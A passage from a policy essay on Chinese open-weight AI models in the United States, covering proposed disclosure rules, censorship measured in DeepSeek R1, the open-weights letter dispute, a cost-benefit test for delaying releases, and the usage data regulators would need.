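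In November the administration was considering a milder proposal, which would make American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it, according to Reuters' sources in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It would cover companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen. The purpose was to discourage the use of Chinese models rather than to measure it, and it was unclear whether the proposal had much support.

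### Chinese rules and censorship abroad

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the public in mainland China to "uphold core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The rules largely don't cover companies that only publish weights for foreigners, but Chinese developers usually train one model for both markets, so the weights they publish reflect some of the restrictions.

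Researchers at the University of Southern California asked DeepSeek R1 more than 600 questions on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. ChinaFile reports that the model gave no answer to fewer than 2% of them. Over 11% of answers did not match the question or the model's own written reasoning, and the researchers found that propaganda-like language was more common than refusal. Comparing answers with the written reasoning probably misses some censorship, because training can slant both in the same way.

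Much of DeepSeek's censorship applies only in its own app and website, so running the weights privately avoids it. Some biases come from training, however, and are hard to remove. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version that it said it had modified to remove these biases.

The title of a ChinaFile article says that censorship does not deter adoption of Chinese models, and the article gives good reasons to think the effect is small. Most companies use models for tasks like tracking orders, where Taiwan never comes up. Many individual users say they care about quality and price. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz counted 22 Chinese apps among the 50 most used generative AI apps, and 19 of those had most of their users outside China.

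But use of Chinese models might have grown even faster without censorship, and the customers most likely to object to it, such as publishers and schools, account for a small part of OpenRouter's traffic. The article also cites Ramp's estimate that only 0.1% of American businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. Some had tried it and then switched to cheap American models, which may have been because of censorship, privacy, quality or price. A better test would be to offer customers the original and an uncensored version of the same model at the same price and see which they choose.

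Censorship does more harm when it deters few people from using a model, because more people read the answers. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago rejects the common reply that American models have restrictions too. She argues that these are usually for safety and are open to public debate, whereas users cannot appeal against Chinese restrictions. She also thinks political censorship can spread false information into subjects that seem unrelated. That is plausible, but the Southern California test cannot confirm it because it covered only sensitive subjects.

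### The dispute over restricting releases

In July 2026, days after reports of a renewed push to ban Chinese models, 25 companies signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). By 2 August, the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

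None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and Nvidia sells chips to everyone, so they had little to lose by signing. OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It says it opposes a ban, but Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses it of wanting to prohibit everything that makes such models useful. Both sides have commercial interests, so their arguments need to be judged on their merits.

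One argument for open weights is that they allow outside scrutiny. Anyone with the weights can test a model for as long as they like, study its internal workings and publish the results without the developer's permission. CAISI and AISI can test closed models too, but few organisations get such access. Critics usually reply that weights reveal a limited amount without the training data, and that a reviewer who finds a serious flaw cannot get it fixed in the copies already in use.

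Access to open weights also matters for defence. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its own systems. Attackers can use the same model, so whether openness helps defenders more depends on whether defenders can act on what they find, which is easier with browsers than with hospital equipment.

I think the strongest argument for open weights is about concentrated power. The order to Anthropic in June came from a single government department. A foreign hospital or ministry can avoid the risk of such an order by running its own weights instead of relying on a closed American model. The letter also points out that closed models can be breached and misused. Still, open weights spread power only over existing models. Alibaba alone decides what the next Qwen will contain and whether to publish it.

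The case for restriction rests mainly on irreversibility. A developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it next month, but one that wrongly publishes cannot take it back. Suppose testing delays a release by *d* months, the public weights would bring benefits worth *b* a month, and there is a probability *p* that testing prevents a release that would do harm *h*. The delay is worth its cost if

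*p* × *q* × *h* > *d* × *b*

where *q* is the chance that nobody else publishes an equally capable model anyway. With a two-month delay, benefits of $50 million a month and a 1% chance of finding a serious danger, testing pays if the harm exceeds $10 billion and *q* is 1. If *q* is only 0.1, the harm has to exceed $100 billion.

Much of the disagreement is about *q*. Opponents of American restrictions assume it is low because Chinese developers would publish regardless. They are mostly right about models that only match existing open-weight ones. But *q* is much higher for the first model to reach a new level of dangerous capability, which is also the model most worth testing. The first developer to publish is now often Chinese, so a testing requirement for American companies alone would miss many of the most important releases. An agreement with Beijing would be worth more than another American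 threshold, and Xi's call for security alongside openness gives at least some basis for an agreement.

Semafor notes that Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but also that all powerful models need safety testing, open or closed. That seems right. Closed models cause harm too, and most open-weight models are far below the level that would justify a delay.

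### The usage data regulators would need

The disclosure plan would produce roughly a public list of companies that use Chinese models, which would be of little help. The list wouldn't distinguish a firm that tests Qwen once a month from one that runs its whole customer service on it. Whoever compiles it would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, is part American and part Chinese, and could reasonably be classified as either.

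More useful data would answer specific questions.

| Question | Data | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| How many customers would a flaw in one model affect? | Customers and uncached tokens, by model and version | Hosts and routers |
| How quickly could they switch? | Number of hosts, and whether firms have tested an alternative | Hosts and deploying firms |
| Where could mistakes injure people or cost them money? | Sector and task | Deploying firms |
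| How much use takes place on private servers? | Surveys of a random sample of firms | Deploying firms |
| Which models do attackers actually use? | Incident reports that name the model and version | Hosts, security companies and police |

Hosts already count tokens for billing, so they could supply much of this data without storing anyone's text. A rule could exempt small hosts and limit publication to totals. The survey of private servers would be less precise, but it is the only item in the table that would begin to measure what router data and download counts leave out.

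Regulators need usage data to interpret incident reports. If investigators trace ten incidents to a model with 40% of all tokens and five to a model with 1%, the second model has 20 times as many incidents per token. A regulator without the usage shares would probably start with the first model, even though its incident rate is lower.
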